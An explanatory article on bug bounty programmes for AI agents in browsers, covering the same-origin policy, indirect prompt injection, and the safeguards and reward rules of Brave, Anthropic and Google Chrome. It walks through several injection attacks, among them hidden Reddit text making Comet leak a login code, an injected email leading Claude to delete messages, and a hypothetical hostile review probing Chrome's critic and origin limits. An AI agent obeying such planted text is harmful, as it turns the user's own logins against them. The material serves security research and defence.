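# Bug bounties for AI agent vulnerabilities in web browsers

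## What a bug bounty pays for and what an agentic browser changes

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outside researchers for privately reporting security flaws to a product's maker. Browser makers took up the idea early because a browser runs code from strangers in the same program that keeps its user logged in to mail, bank and workplace accounts. Since about 2025, AI companies and established browser makers have shipped agentic browsers, in which an AI model, either built in or added through an extension, can read pages and click, type and navigate for the user. In an example from the University of Washington, a user asks for a holiday plan, and the agent opens tabs to research routes and restaurants, makes the reservations and adds them to the user's calendar.

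Several vendors now pay for reports of flaws in these agents too, but such flaws don't fit traditional bounties well. A traditional bounty pays for finding code that does something its developers didn't intend, but an agent can leak the contents of a mailbox while all the browser's code runs as intended.

Netscape announced its "Bugs Bounty" in October 1995, for test versions of the Navigator 2.0 browser. Newsbytes' *Netscape Offers Rewards To "Bug Catchers"* (1995) gives the top prize as $1,000 for a severe security bug, with company merchandise for lesser ones. Few firms followed, and Decipher's *Lawyers, Bugs, and Money* (2021) says bounties took off only nine years later, when Mozilla (2004), the foundation behind the Firefox browser, offered $500 for each critical security bug. Google matched that base reward for Chrome in January 2010 and offered $1,337 for severe or clever finds, according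 to Chromium Blog's *Encouraging More Chromium Security Research* (2010). That July, Goodin (2010) reported in The Register that Mozilla had gone to $3,000 and Google, two days later, to $3,133.70. Mozilla still runs the Firefox programme, which Mozilla's *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026) describes as the longest-running of all, and now has stricter requirements for proof. Google paid $17.1 million to 747 researchers across all its products in 2025, according to TechRadar's *Google will now pay up to $1.5 million*.

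### From report to payment

Chrome's programme is a good example because Google publishes most of how it works. Suppose a researcher discovers that a specially built web page can read what is open in another tab. The researcher first checks the programme's scope, meaning the products and kinds of flaw for which it accepts reports and pays. Google's *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* cover nearly any security bug in the released and test versions, including bugs in third-party components that ship with Chrome and in most unfinished features that a setting turns on. They exclude bugs in code less than 48 hours old, which Google's engineers are probably still fixing themselves.

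The researcher then files a report that only a few people at the project can open. It should contain a proof of concept (a small file that triggers the flaw) and numbered steps to reproduce the result. Google rewards only the first *actionable* report of a flaw it did not already know about, so a report without a working demonstration can lose the reward to a later one that includes one. Google pays nothing to a researcher who reports through a broker. The *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program (VRP) News and FAQ*, published by Chromium, the open-source project Chrome is built on, acknowledges that brokers may pay more, but says their customers use the flaws to attack people.

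The next step is triage, the vendor's first assessment of whether a report is valid, in scope and new, and of how severe the flaw is. Chromium's *Life of a Security Issue* assigns this to a "security shepherd", who reproduces the flaw, looks for duplicates, works out which versions it affects and assigns a developer. Chromium's *Severity Guidelines* set four levels. A critical flaw gives an attacker control of the underlying computer with the user's full privileges, and Chrome aims to get a patch to all users in under 30 days. A high-severity flaw, such as the tab-reading bug, lets an attacker run code as another website or read another website's data, and the target is 60 days. Medium flaws leak limited information or do harm only in combination with others, and low ones have very narrow effects. The rating falls if the attack depends on unusual conditions. If it depends on clicks that no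 realistic user would make, Chromium generally will not treat it as a security bug.

After the developer commits a fix, a panel sets the reward based on the flaw's severity, its impact and the quality of the report, and Google pays it. When the fix reaches the stable version of Chrome, the flaw gets a CVE, a public identifier for a specific vulnerability, and the release notes credit the finder. The report normally becomes public 14 weeks after the fix. Reporting a flaw privately and publishing it only after a fix or an agreed delay is called coordinated disclosure.

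Much of this process relies on the flaw being reproducible. The shepherd opens the same file in the same version of Chrome and expects the same result.

### A bank in one tab, a hostile site in another

The tab-reading bug ranks high because it breaks the rule that the rest of web security depends on. If a user is logged in to a bank in one tab and has a hostile site open in another, both pages run scripts in the same browser, which holds the bank login. Without that rule, the hostile script could fetch the account page and read the balance.

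The same-origin policy is the rule that stops it. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, define the origin of a page *w* as a triple:

o(w) = (scheme(w), host(w), port(w))

The scheme is http or https, the host is the site's name, and the port is a number usually left at its default. The browser labels every script and piece of data with the origin of its page, and a script gets the data only if the two labels are identical. Two pages on the same host have different origins if one uses http and the other https. When the hostile script requests the balance, the browser refuses because the labels differ. A user who copies the balance and pastes it into the other tab breaks no rule, since a person has authorised the transfer.

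Cross-site scripting (XSS) gets around the policy by running the attacker's code as part of a trusted site's own page. Say the bank shows customers messages from other customers without sanitising them, that is, without removing or disarming any code in them. An attacker sends a message containing a script. When the victim opens it, the script runs with the bank's origin, so the policy lets it read the account, and it can send the details to the attacker. The flaw is in the bank's site, and the bank fixes it by sanitising messages. Universal XSS is worse because the flaw is in the browser and gives the attacker the same power over any site the user has open.

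In all of this, the browser decides based on where content came from, however convincing a hostile page is.

### What the agent adds

With an agent it does matter. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) describes how the software around a current agent's model passes it each page as a screenshot or as text derived from the page's markup. Neither preserves the origin labels in a form the model can rely on, so an advertisement and the site's own checkout button reach the model as text of equal standing. According to figures Iqbal cites, 92% of pages carry material from at least one third party, and a typical site in the top thousand draws on 66 of them.

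The agent also acts with the user's logins. Iqbal applies an old computer security term, "confused deputy", which means a program that is tricked into using its legitimate authority for someone who lacks it. The hostile site in the second tab still cannot read the bank page, but the agent has the user's access, so it can read the page and type what it finds into the hostile site. Wang and colleagues identify the agent's interaction history as the channel, since what the agent saw on one page stays available to it on the next. In the browser, this resembles the user copying and pasting, although the user never decided to do it.

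Older safeguards also depend on a person being present. A browser asks the user before letting a site use the camera, and it shows the site's address so the user can notice a wrong one. Chromium's discount for attacks that need unlikely clicks rests on a similar assumption. It is unclear how far that discount should apply to attacks on an agent, which may follow any instruction on a page to click something.

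### One injection, step by step

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content that the agent reads, such as a web page or a calendar invite, and the model follows them as if they came from the user. The attacker needs no access to the conversation between user and agent, only a way to place text where the agent will look. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) credits the concept to Greshake and colleagues and to Liu and colleagues. The Greshake paper, *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), predates the current agentic browsers.

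Suppose a user clicks once to ask the browser for a summary of a long discussion thread. Days earlier, somebody posted a comment there containing hidden instructions for AI assistants, for instance in white text on a white background. The browser passes the page's text, including the hidden comment, to the model along with the user's request. The model can't reliably distinguish the user's instructions from the commenter's, so it may treat the comment as part of the task. Without further action from the user, the agent then opens the user's webmail, which requires no password because the user is already logged in, and reads a message. It posts the contents somewhere the attacker can retrieve them, perhaps as a reply in the same thread.

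In August 2025, Chaikin and Sahib published an attack of this kind in *Agentic Browser Security*. They targeted Comet, the agentic browser of the AI company Perplexity, by hiding instructions behind a spoiler tag in a Reddit comment. When the user pressed the summary button, Comet looked up the user's email address in their Perplexity account, requested a one-time login code, read the code in Gmail, and posted both the address and the code as a reply on Reddit. An attacker could use them to take over the Perplexity account. Chaikin and Sahib work for Brave, which makes a competing browser, but Perplexity acknowledged the vulnerability.

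Prompt injection closely resembles XSS, since in both cases content that a stranger adds to a page gets authority it should not have. But the usual remedy, a sanitiser, does not work here because it looks for code and the comment contains only prose. A script injected into the bank's page gives the attacker access to the bank's site, while a successful prompt injection may give access to every site where the user is logged in.

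### Three ways for an agent to go wrong

What happened in that thread involved more than one flaw. The model acted on a comment, but Chaikin and Sahib also question why a request for a summary came with the power to open webmail. These two problems need different fixes, and a third problem involves no attacker.

When text on a page manipulates the model, the weakness is in the model's judgment, and the outcome can vary from one attempt to the next. Iqbal describes a test in which researchers sent Comet to buy a watch from a fake Walmart shop. In some runs, it filled in the saved address and card details and completed the purchase without asking. Iqbal also planted attacks on 1,091 captured real web pages, and 73.1% of them got through a conventional planner, a model that reads the whole page and decides what to do. His own design shows the model one page element at a time. It let through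 12.8% of the attacks, and those led at most to a request for the user's consent. He built both the attacks and the defence, so the difference between the two rates calls for some caution, but even the lower rate is well above zero. Vendors can reduce such rates with training and filters, but OpenAI, in a statement that Iqbal quotes, calls prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

The software around the model can also expose too much power, which is a more familiar kind of bug. In *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), the security firm Trail of Bits blames missing isolation between the agent and the rest of the browser, and recommends extending the same-origin policy to agents. Roesner and Kohlbrenner compared seven agentic browsers in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (2026) and found that they differ widely in what the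 agent may access. In the least restrictive ones, a hostile site that succeeds with an injection can use the agent to bypass the policy.

A vendor can fix this kind of flaw with a security boundary, a limit that the software itself enforces. Any way of crossing the boundary then counts as a flaw, whatever the model was told. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a boundary that restricts the agent to origins relevant to the task. Iqbal objects that when a third-party script writes text into the main page, that text carries the main site's origin and so passes Chrome's check. On the pages he crawled, the browser's standard labelling attributed 58.7% of third-party elements to the site itself.

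Finally, an agent can do damage without an attacker. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a user asks the agent to summarise a page in a text box on that page, which also displays a second site inside a frame. The agent includes the framed site in its summary, so private data from one origin ends up in the other. They tested five agentic browsers and six underlying models, mostly on synthetic pages, and report that such leaks were frequent both with and without an attacker. Their remedy is also software, which labels what the agent reads by origin and asks the user before data crosses between origins. It reduced the violation rate to zero on their own benchmark. Parker similarly presents Chrome's confirmation prompts as a guard against both model mistakes and hostile content. Bounties seldom had reason to consider mistakes without an attacker, but OpenAI will now pay for reports of harmful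 actions by its own agents, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*.

A single report will often involve both a manipulated model and an exposed capability, and the vendor then has to decide which of the two it is paying for.

### Hijacking is not jailbreaking

In agent hijacking, a successful injection makes the agent act for the attacker with the user's access. OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty* describes it as attacker text reliably taking over a victim's agent and making it do something harmful or leak sensitive information. A jailbreak is a user's own prompt that makes a model break its content rules, for example by giving an answer it would normally refuse.

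Jailbreaking and hijacking use overlapping techniques. Wang and colleagues improved the text they planted on web pages with TAP, a method for finding jailbreaks in which one model repeatedly rewrites a prompt while another scores the attempts. The person who writes a jailbreak also receives its output, but in a hijacking, text written by a stranger harms the user, who might ask only for a summary and lose their mailbox.

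Most agent bounties pay for hijacking and exclude jailbreaks, which fits the older purpose of browser security, protecting users from other people's pages. Google has given another reason. According to the news report *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K*, the company sends complaints about generated content, such as hate speech, to the feedback channel inside the product because the remedy is long-term training of the whole model. That reason alone doesn't explain the exclusion, since retraining is also part of the remedy for a model that can be manipulated by hidden comments, and vendors pay for those reports. The main reason is probably that hijacking has a victim.

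## Early-access releases at Brave and Anthropic

A hijacked agent harms its user, so vendors can limit the damage from unknown flaws by starting with a small number of users. In an early-access release, a vendor offers an unfinished feature only to volunteers, through a test build, a limited pilot or an opt-in setting. Brave and Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, released browser agents this way. Brave offered outside researchers double rewards for flaws in its agent, while Anthropic relied mostly on its own testing and published the results.

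### Brave's release and the doubled rewards

Brave announced its agent, AI browsing, on 10 December 2025. The agent works through Leo, the browser's built-in assistant, and Brave was already developing it when Chaikin and Sahib published their attack on Comet. According to Thurrott's *Brave Makes New AI Browsing Mode Available for Early Testing*, users could get it at launch only in Nightly and had to turn on a feature flag, a switch on a secondary settings page for experimental features. Brave typically tries out new features in Nightly before moving them to Beta and then to Release, the version most people use.

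On 5 May 2026, Brave added a note to its announcement that the feature had moved from Nightly to all release channels, though users still have to turn on the flag. Maruccia's *Brave is charging $60 for a version of its browser* cites the company's figure of more than 115 million users, so the move made the feature available to far more people than would ever install a test build. Clubic's *Brave vend son index aux IA* still describes the feature as in testing.

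In the announcement, Brave promises double the usual reward for valid, in-scope security issues in AI browsing "in this early release phase". Brave kept that sentence when it added the May note and still presents the feature as an early test, so the doubled reward appears to still apply. Brave gives no end date.

For details, the announcement links to Brave's page on HackerOne, a platform that hosts bounty programmes for many companies. An old copy of the policy on that page, whose change log ends in May 2021, lists approximate rewards. Brave may have changed them since, so the doubled amounts below are only a guide.

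| Kind of flaw | Usual reward | Doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Publicly known flaw in another browser or platform that also works in Brave | $50 | $100 |
| Little risk, not a priority to fix | up to $100 | up to $200 |
| Minor problem, probably not fixed in the next release | up to $250 | up to $500 |
| Real risk to users, fixed in a scheduled release | up to $500 | up to $1,000 |
| Severe, probably fixed before the next scheduled release | up to $1,000 "and beyond" | up to $2,000 and beyond |

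Most awards under that policy were between $50 and $300, or $100 to $600 if doubled. Brave can pay more for a severe flaw, but even $2,000 is less than the $3,000 Mozilla offered in 2010. That is modest pay for someone who may have to get past several layers of defence.

Some of the policy's rules are also hard to apply to an AI agent. Brave excludes flaws it already knows about, and it asks researchers to combine reports if one fix would resolve them all. If ten differently worded comments all fool the model because it can't tell a commenter from its user, they would count as one flaw on a strict reading, and Brave already acknowledges that flaw in its announcement. The policy also excludes reports without clear steps to reproduce the problem, but Brave warns in the announcement that the same request can produce different results at different times. The programme had received prompt injection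 reports before Leo could browse. *Brave Software* (2025), by stellersjay, describes an injection through a GitHub patch, a file of proposed code changes. A researcher probably has a stronger claim if the attack also breaks one of the limits Brave built around the model.

### The safeguards that researchers can attack

The main limit is a separate browser profile. When a user turns on AI browsing, Brave creates a new profile with its own cookies, logins, caches and site data, and carries over none from the user's regular profile. If the attack on Comet had been tried on Brave's agent, the agent would have found a Gmail login page instead of an open mailbox. Any way for the agent to reach the regular profile's data would be a clear security flaw, regardless of the model's instructions. However, a user who logs in to webmail inside the agent's profile presumably loses much of this protection.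 The uses Brave suggests for the agent, such as comparing products, checking promo codes and summarising news, mostly don't need an account.

Brave also uses a second model, the "alignment checker", to review what the first one proposes. The checker receives Brave's standing instructions, the user's request and the first model's response, but no raw content from the website. If the user has asked for a summary of a thread and the first model proposes to open webmail, the checker can detect the mismatch without reading the comment that caused it. The browser then warns the user and asks for explicit permission. Chrome has a similar model, which Parker calls the User Alignment Critic.

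Brave acknowledges that a hostile page can still attack the second model, the checker, by manipulating the first model into writing the attack in its response. Broad requests are probably a problem too, because if the user has asked the agent to "deal with" an inbox, almost any action on a message could look like part of the task.

Other limits don't depend on a model's judgment. The agent cannot open the browser's internal pages, such as its settings, or the Chrome Web Store, where it might install an extension. It also cannot open sites on Safe Browsing's list of known dangerous sites, or pages without HTTPS, the encryption that stops others on the network from altering a page. These rules are easy to test, and violations are easy to prove. But the rules do little about hidden instructions on a legitimate site, and would not have blocked the Reddit thread used in the Comet attack.

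Brave decided against asking users to approve the agent's access to each site. It argues that frequent prompts with little context train people to ignore warnings, so it prompts users only about actions that the checker flags as risky. This spares users many pointless clicks, but if an attack gets past the checker, the user has no prompt to reject. Brave says it may reconsider after hearing from users and researchers. Users can watch the agent work in an open tab and pause it, and the agent cannot delete its own session logs.

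Brave calls these protections the minimum for even an early test and tells testers that the protections "do not eliminate risks such as prompt injection". It warns of both malicious websites and model mistakes that harm the user without an attacker. The double reward is for "security issues", and the announcement does not specify whether these include such mistakes.

### Anthropic's pilot

In *Piloting Claude in Chrome*, Anthropic announced in August 2025 that it would let 1,000 subscribers to its Max plan try an agent that runs as a Chrome extension, then called Claude for Chrome. Unlike Brave's agent, the extension uses the user's existing logins, so Anthropic tried to limit who used it and where. It wanted trusted testers who were comfortable with Claude acting for them and whose computers weren't used for anything safety-critical or sensitive. It advised them to start with sites they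 trusted and to avoid those with financial, legal or medical information, and it blocked the extension from sites offering financial services, adult content or pirated content.

Testers could grant or revoke access site by site, the approach Brave rejected. Claude also required confirmation before publishing, making purchases or sharing personal data, although an experimental "autonomous mode" let it act with fewer interruptions.

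Anthropic opened the extension to all Max subscribers on 24 November 2025 and to its other paid plans on 18 December. By late August 2026 it had declared the product ready for general release. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes a classifier, a model trained to sort safe from unsafe actions, that compares what Claude is about to do with what the user asked for. The classifier blocks actions that don't match, and by default users no longer approve each step. Anthropic started by asking users to approve actions and has moved much closer to Brave's approach, in which a model determines whether an action looks wrong.

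### What the attack success rates measure

Anthropic published attack success rates, the share of attempted attacks that succeed, at each stage. Its first test had 123 cases covering 29 attack scenarios, all in autonomous mode. In one, an attacker posed as the user's employer and emailed a request to delete emails for "mailbox hygiene", and Claude deleted them without checking with the user. Attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them. On a smaller set of four attack types specific to browsers, such as hidden form fields and instructions in a tab's title, the rate fell from 35.7% to zero.

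The programmer Simon Willison called 11.2% "still a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that it could be a good idea to release such agents without complete protection. His judgment seems fair for an agent with access to a mailbox, because an attacker can place the same text on many pages with almost no effort and needs it to work only some of the time.

In November 2025 Anthropic switched to a tougher test, using an automated attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each test environment. Without safeguards, 8.0% of the attacks that Claude Opus 4.5, the newest model at the time, encountered were successful. The safeguards from the August launch reduced this only to 7.6%, and the improved ones to 1.4%. For the three other models tested, the August safeguards lowered the rate by 8% to 22% of its starting value. They had roughly halved it on the original fixed set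 of cases, so they were much less useful against an attacker that could keep trying. Anthropic wrote that a rate of 1% "still represents meaningful risk".

By mid-2026, Anthropic reported an attack success rate below 0.08% for Claude Opus 4.8 on internal tests that again combined known techniques. Its newest models then reached zero on the evaluation dating from the pilot, even without the additional safeguards, and Anthropic retired that evaluation. The replacement uses stronger attacks from professional red-teamers, who attack a system for its maker to find flaws.

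| Test | Model | Before safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025, 123 fixed cases | Claude (version not given) | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| November 2025, automated attacker | Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| 2026, attacks from professionals | Opus 4.5 | 17.6% | 16.7% (safeguards of November 2025) |
| 2026, attacks from professionals | Opus 5 | 3.8% | 0% |

With the best safeguards of November 2025, Opus 4.5 let through 1.4% of attacks on that month's test and 16.7% on the later one. Anthropic changed some settings and the grading method between the two, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but most of the gap probably comes from the better attacks. People who installed the extension in late 2025 because of the 1.4% figure were more exposed to skilled attackers than it suggested. The zero for Opus 5 may also understate the risk. Claude Fable 5, another current model, still let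 through 0.3% with the full safeguards, all in cases Anthropic judged low-severity.

### Were outside reports paid?

In its pilot announcement, Anthropic asked testers for feedback and did not mention a reward. Outside researchers could report flaws through HackerOne, and the security firm Koi did so on 26 December 2025, eight days after the extension opened to all paid plans. The flaw let any website give Claude instructions as if the user had typed them, without the user clicking anything.

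The extension accepted messages from any address under claude.ai, and it passed one type of message straight to Claude as a request. One such address still hosted an outdated version of a CAPTCHA made by Arkose Labs, which had an XSS flaw. A hostile page could load the CAPTCHA invisibly, run a script inside it and use that script to message the extension. Koi demonstrated stealing a token that gave lasting access to the victim's Gmail, Google Drive and contacts.

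Anthropic's attack success rates could not have revealed this flaw, because they measure how often Claude follows instructions it should distrust, and here the instructions arrived as the user's own request. Anthropic confirmed the report within a day and fixed the extension on 15 January 2026 by accepting messages only from the exact address claude.ai. Arkose Labs fixed the puzzle in February. In its account, Koi praises the quick response but doesn't mention a payment.

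The rules became clearer on 7 May 2026, when Anthropic (2026) closed its vulnerability disclosure programme, a channel for reporting flaws that usually carries no reward, and sent researchers to its bug bounty instead. The bounty policy it published that day covers flaws in its "infrastructure and code", which fits Koi's finding well. The policy excludes problems with model content and responses, including jailbreaks, but Anthropic doesn't say whether that exclusion applies to prompt injection. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* is no obvious alternative, because it is for universal jailbreaks, which work whatever the question. A researcher who hijacks Claude using only a hidden comment therefore can't count on being paid by either programme.

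Under the May policy, Anthropic also treats flaws in research previews and beta features as "non-core" for the first month after release. Anthropic doesn't explain there how this affects the reward, but the label presumably lowers it. Brave, by contrast, pays more while a feature is new.

### What early access buys and what it costs

The clearest benefit of early access is that it exposes fewer people while the vendor learns. Brave's *Prompt injection flaw in Opera Neon* gives an example from Opera's agentic browser, which was still in early access. In October 2025, Brave reported that hidden text on a page could make Neon's agent open the user's Opera account page and send their email address to an attacker. Opera closed the report as "Not Applicable" after three days, then told Brave three days later that it had done so by accident. Brave waited to publish until it had confirmed that the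 fix worked. The same triage mistake would have left many more people at risk in a browser open to the general public.

A small release also gives the vendor time to replace defences that don't work. Anthropic's August safeguards did little against an automated attacker, but the company had better ones by the time it opened the extension to all Max subscribers in November. Brave can still add per-site prompts without disrupting millions of users.

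These benefits disappear if the vendor keeps the early-access label but lets the audience grow. Months before Anthropic declared Claude's extension generally available, Koi put its number of users at over 3 million. Brave's agent is now in every release channel and is still an early test, although the flag probably keeps most people from using it.

A small early release has limits as a test because volunteers who install test builds or join waiting lists don't browse like everyone else. Privacy Guides' *Brave adds experimental agentic AI browsing feature* (2025) notes that the agent's separate profile cannot read the main profile's cookies. This protects testers, but the test then reveals little about an agent that works inside a user's real accounts. Anthropic wanted to learn from authentic use, yet it steered its testers away from banking, legal and medical sites, where a hijacking would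 do the most harm. Criminals also have little reason to write attacks for 1,000 people. A pilot without incidents is therefore weak evidence that a wider release will be safe, and the vendor has to rely on red-teamers and paid researchers for attacks.

Those researchers have to work with code that keeps changing. In August 2026, *Brave browser is testing WebMCP* (Cubbins, 2026) reported that Brave was trying out a way for Leo to interact with websites directly, without navigating their pages as a person would. Some of what researchers have learned about how Leo reads and clicks may no longer apply, and the new method will need its own testing.

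Brave's doubling of the reward is reasonable because a report about a design flaw is most useful before the design has spread, though the sums may be too small to attract many specialists. Anthropic treats new releases as non-core for a month, which makes sense for bugs that its own engineers would soon have found anyway. But a researcher who finds a deeper flaw in the first week has a reason to hold the report back until the month is over, at the risk that somebody else files it first.

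## Google Chrome's rewards for breaching the agent's security boundaries

On 8 December 2025, Parker, of Chrome's security team, announced that Google would pay up to $20,000 for serious vulnerabilities that breach the "security boundaries" of Chrome's agent, which runs on Google's Gemini models and was then in preview. Brave, by contrast, pays extra for any valid security issue in its agent. Researchers can earn Google's reward only if the boundaries are definite enough to break, so the value of the offer depends on how Google designed the agent.

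### What Google pays for

The Hacker News' *Google Adds Layered Defenses to Chrome* (2025) lists three results of an indirect prompt injection that qualify:

- The agent takes a harmful action without asking the user to confirm it.
- Sensitive data leaves the browser before the user has an effective chance to refuse.
- The attack gets past a mitigation that should have stopped it.

An injection that merely makes the model write something odd is not on the list.

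The announcement leaves the details to the rules of Chrome's Vulnerability Reward Program (VRP). Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* confirms that the programme added reward categories for AI features in 2025, but the current amount for each category is unconfirmed. The March 2025 edition of Google's rules predates those categories, and Google changed Chrome's rewards again in April and October 2026.

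The March 2025 edition shows how Google valued comparable flaws. It offered up to $30,000 for universal XSS or for bypassing site isolation, Chrome's practice of keeping each site's data in a separate process. It offered up to $25,000 for leaks of user information. The largest reward, $250,000, was for escaping the sandbox that separates a web page's code from the rest of the computer.

Parker writes that a hijacked agent with access to arbitrary sites can create "what is effectively a Site Isolation bypass". If the March amounts still applied in December, Google was offering a third less for this kind of bypass than for a direct one. Part of the reason may be that an injection may work in only some runs. The rules also cut the reward if an attack needs the user's help, and an injection needs a user who has given the agent a task.

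### The limits around the planning model

In Chrome, a planning model reads the page and proposes the agent's next action. Google trains the model on known attacks and uses "spotlighting", which directs it to prefer instructions from the user and the system over text on the page. Parker still describes the planner as inherently vulnerable to injection, and the other defences are there for when it fails.

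One of them is the User Alignment Critic, a separate Gemini-based model that approves or rejects each proposed action. It resembles Brave's alignment checker but receives only metadata about the action, while Brave's checker also receives the first model's response. This gives a hostile page less opportunity to influence the critic, although Parker claims only that the web cannot poison it "directly". When the critic rejects an action, it sends the planner the reason, and the planner tries another approach. After repeated failures, the planner can return control to the user.

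Agent Origin Sets limit which web origins the agent can access. For each task, Chrome is meant to keep a list of origins that the agent may only read and another of origins where it may also click and type. If a user wants the ingredients for a recipe, for instance, the agent might be allowed to read the recipe site and fill a basket at a grocery site. A gating function determines which origins are relevant, and the planner cannot add one unless the function approves it. Like the critic, this function doesn't process untrusted web content.

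The browser can enforce part of this by withholding text from the model. If an advertisement is in a frame from an unlisted origin, the planner never receives its contents. But as Iqbal found, much third-party material carries the main site's origin, so this measure can't exclude it.

Google first shipped a simpler version that tracked only the read-writable set. Parker explains that the right balance is hard to find before seeing how the limits affect real tasks. The first release did not fully enforce the boundary between reading and writing described in the full design, so a researcher who showed the agent typing on a site it only needed to read might have found a case where Google hadn't yet built the limit.

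Another check covers web addresses that the model generates. After reading a private message, the planner could put its text into an address on the attacker's server and open that address. The server would then record the message as part of the request. Chrome therefore restricts model-generated addresses to known, public ones, which should block an address made up to carry a private message.

Chrome also asks the user before the agent visits a site on a list of sensitive ones, such as banks and medical portals, and before it signs in with Google Password Manager. The model has no direct access to the stored passwords. Parker makes a weaker commitment for purchases, payments, messages and other consequential actions, saying only that the agent "will try to" pause first.

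Finally, a classifier checks every page the agent sees for indirect prompt injections. It runs alongside the planner and blocks actions that are based on content it classifies as a deliberate attack. Parker acknowledges that the classifier cannot catch everything.

Some of these defences are easier to test than others. The address check and the list of sensitive sites are fixed rules, while the critic and the classifier are models that can make mistakes. A technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, whom The Hacker News identifies as David C, recommends concentrating on fixed safeguards because language models don't enforce a boundary between instructions and data in a prompt. Fixed rules also suit a bounty because, as with Brave's, a violation is easy to prove.

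### A hostile review, layer by layer

Suppose a user asks the agent to find a well-reviewed kettle at an online shop and put it in the basket. One review contains hidden instructions to open the user's webmail, copy the newest message and send it to an attacker.

Chrome blocks the resulting action if the classifier recognises the attack. Otherwise, the planner may propose opening the webmail. A researcher who achieved only that would probably have nothing to report, because Chromium's *Chrome Security FAQ* treats page content influencing an AI feature as normal, even when the user cannot see that content. It also does not count a failure to remove hidden text as a vulnerability, since no filter can remove it in all cases.

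The webmail is a new origin, so a variant of the critic has to check whether it is relevant to buying a kettle, and should reject it. Approving it would be a model's mistake, but if Chrome opens the webmail without running the check, the software has failed to enforce its own boundary, which looks much more like a traditional security bug. Chrome is supposed to run the check even when a page redirects on its own, so a redirect that avoided the check would also be a good finding.

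The attack has a better chance if the user has also asked the agent to look for a discount code in their email. The webmail is then relevant to the task, so the origin limits no longer keep the agent out of it. If the planner tries to send the message by including it in an address on the attacker's server, the address check should stop it. A request that gets through would be a strong case for a reward, since it breaks a fixed rule and leaks private data without the user's approval.

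Chromium treats the case differently if the agent only displays such an address as a link and the user clicks it. The same data may reach the same server, but Chromium does not consider this a new way to attack someone, since web pages can already contain links.

The attacker could also have the agent post the message as a review on the shop's site. The shop is already a writable origin because the agent needs to click and type there to fill the basket. The address check doesn't help because the agent is filling in a form. The remaining defenses are the critic, which should detect that writing a review is unrelated to filling a basket, and the confirmation prompt for consequential actions.

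If both fail, all the mistakes may have been model errors. The attack still matches the second result on The Hacker News's list, because private data has left without the user being able to refuse. Google's distinction between a breach and a model error therefore seems to depend heavily on the harm, and several model errors in a row can amount to a security flaw if together they expose the user's email.

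An attack can also stay within the user's task. Suppose the attacker uses the hidden text only to tell the agent that the attacker's overpriced kettle has the best reviews. Adding it to the basket fits the user's request and needs no new site, so the critic and the origin limits are unlikely to block it. The user can still notice the price before paying. Google would probably class this as a model error, because Chromium does not count control over an AI feature's output as a security issue unless it leads to further harm.

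The scope of the category for bypassed mitigations is less clear. It could cover any text that the classifier misses, but the FAQ suggests that the researcher must also show what the miss allowed an attacker to do.

### What a report has to show

Windows Report's *Google Quietly Sets New AI Security Rules in Chrome* describes the AI section of the FAQ as Google's first dedicated security rules for AI in its browser. Chromium says only that injections that cause harmful actions "may be considered security issues". It asks researchers for a recording that starts in a fresh session and every file used in the demonstration. If a Gemini session is involved, it would also like the model version and access to that session.

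A fresh session helps because earlier messages might otherwise explain the agent's behaviour. The recording also shows that the attack worked at least once, which is useful if Google can't reproduce it. But the FAQ sets no minimum success rate, so it is unclear how Google would treat an attack that works once in twenty attempts.

Chromium excludes anything the user enters into the AI feature, even a malicious prompt that an attacker tricked them into copying from a website and pasting in. This goes further than the usual exclusion for jailbreaks, because the user can be the victim. Chromium argues that people often paste text into Chrome, so the browser has to trust what they enter. The same prompt may qualify if the agent reads it on a web page.

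If the AI feature displays text from a page without sanitizing it, code in that text can run inside the feature, which is a form of cross-site scripting (XSS). Chromium accepts reports of this and asks for the same evidence. Injecting the code with the browser's developer tools doesn't count, since a website could not do that.

Researchers seeking rewards also compete with Google's own testing. Parker describes an automated red-teaming system that builds malicious websites in a closed test environment to try to divert Chrome's agent. Security researchers write the initial attacks, and language models generate more from them. Google prioritises attacks that can reach many people, such as those in social media posts and advertisements, and attacks that could do lasting harm, such as by making payments or stealing credentials. After each change to the defences, engineers can see whether attacks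 succeed more or less often. Parker gives no figures for Chrome, so readers cannot compare its progress with the rates Anthropic published.

Google's automated red-teaming could reduce what outside researchers earn. Under the March 2025 rules, Google is unlikely to pay for a report of something it would have fixed anyway. Chromium also treats a bug as already known, and therefore ineligible, if one of Google's fuzzers (programs that feed software unusual input to make it fail) finds it within 48 hours of the report. If Google applies the same principle to its automated red-teaming, a reworded version of an attack the system has already generated may earn nothing. A new way around the address check would be more likely to earn a reward, because the researcher can show exactly which rule failed.

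### The extension that took over the Gemini panel

An attacker could exploit CVE-2026-0628, a flaw in Chrome's AI features, without fooling a model. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that a malicious browser extension could take over the panel where Chrome displays Gemini. Unit 42 reported the flaw privately, and Google fixed it in January 2026.

The panel loads Google's Gemini web app inside the browser's own interface. Extensions can often change pages in ordinary tabs, as ad blockers do, but an extension gains little by changing the Gemini app there. In the panel, Chrome gives the same app extra powers so that Gemini can help with what the user is doing. Chrome failed to keep extensions out of the app in the panel, so an extension with fairly common permissions could run its own code there and use those powers.

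According to Unit 42, once a victim had installed the extension, an attacker could have turned on the camera and microphone, taken screenshots of open websites and read files on the computer. The extension did not need to request permission for any of this, so one that appeared to do something modest could have gained much more access than the user had agreed to.

The defences against prompt injection would not have helped much. The critic checks actions that the planner proposes, and the classifier looks for hostile text on pages, but the attacker's code was already running in a trusted part of the browser. Koi's attack on Claude's extension also entered through the software around the model. In both cases, the vendor could fix the flaw by restricting who could reach the AI feature.

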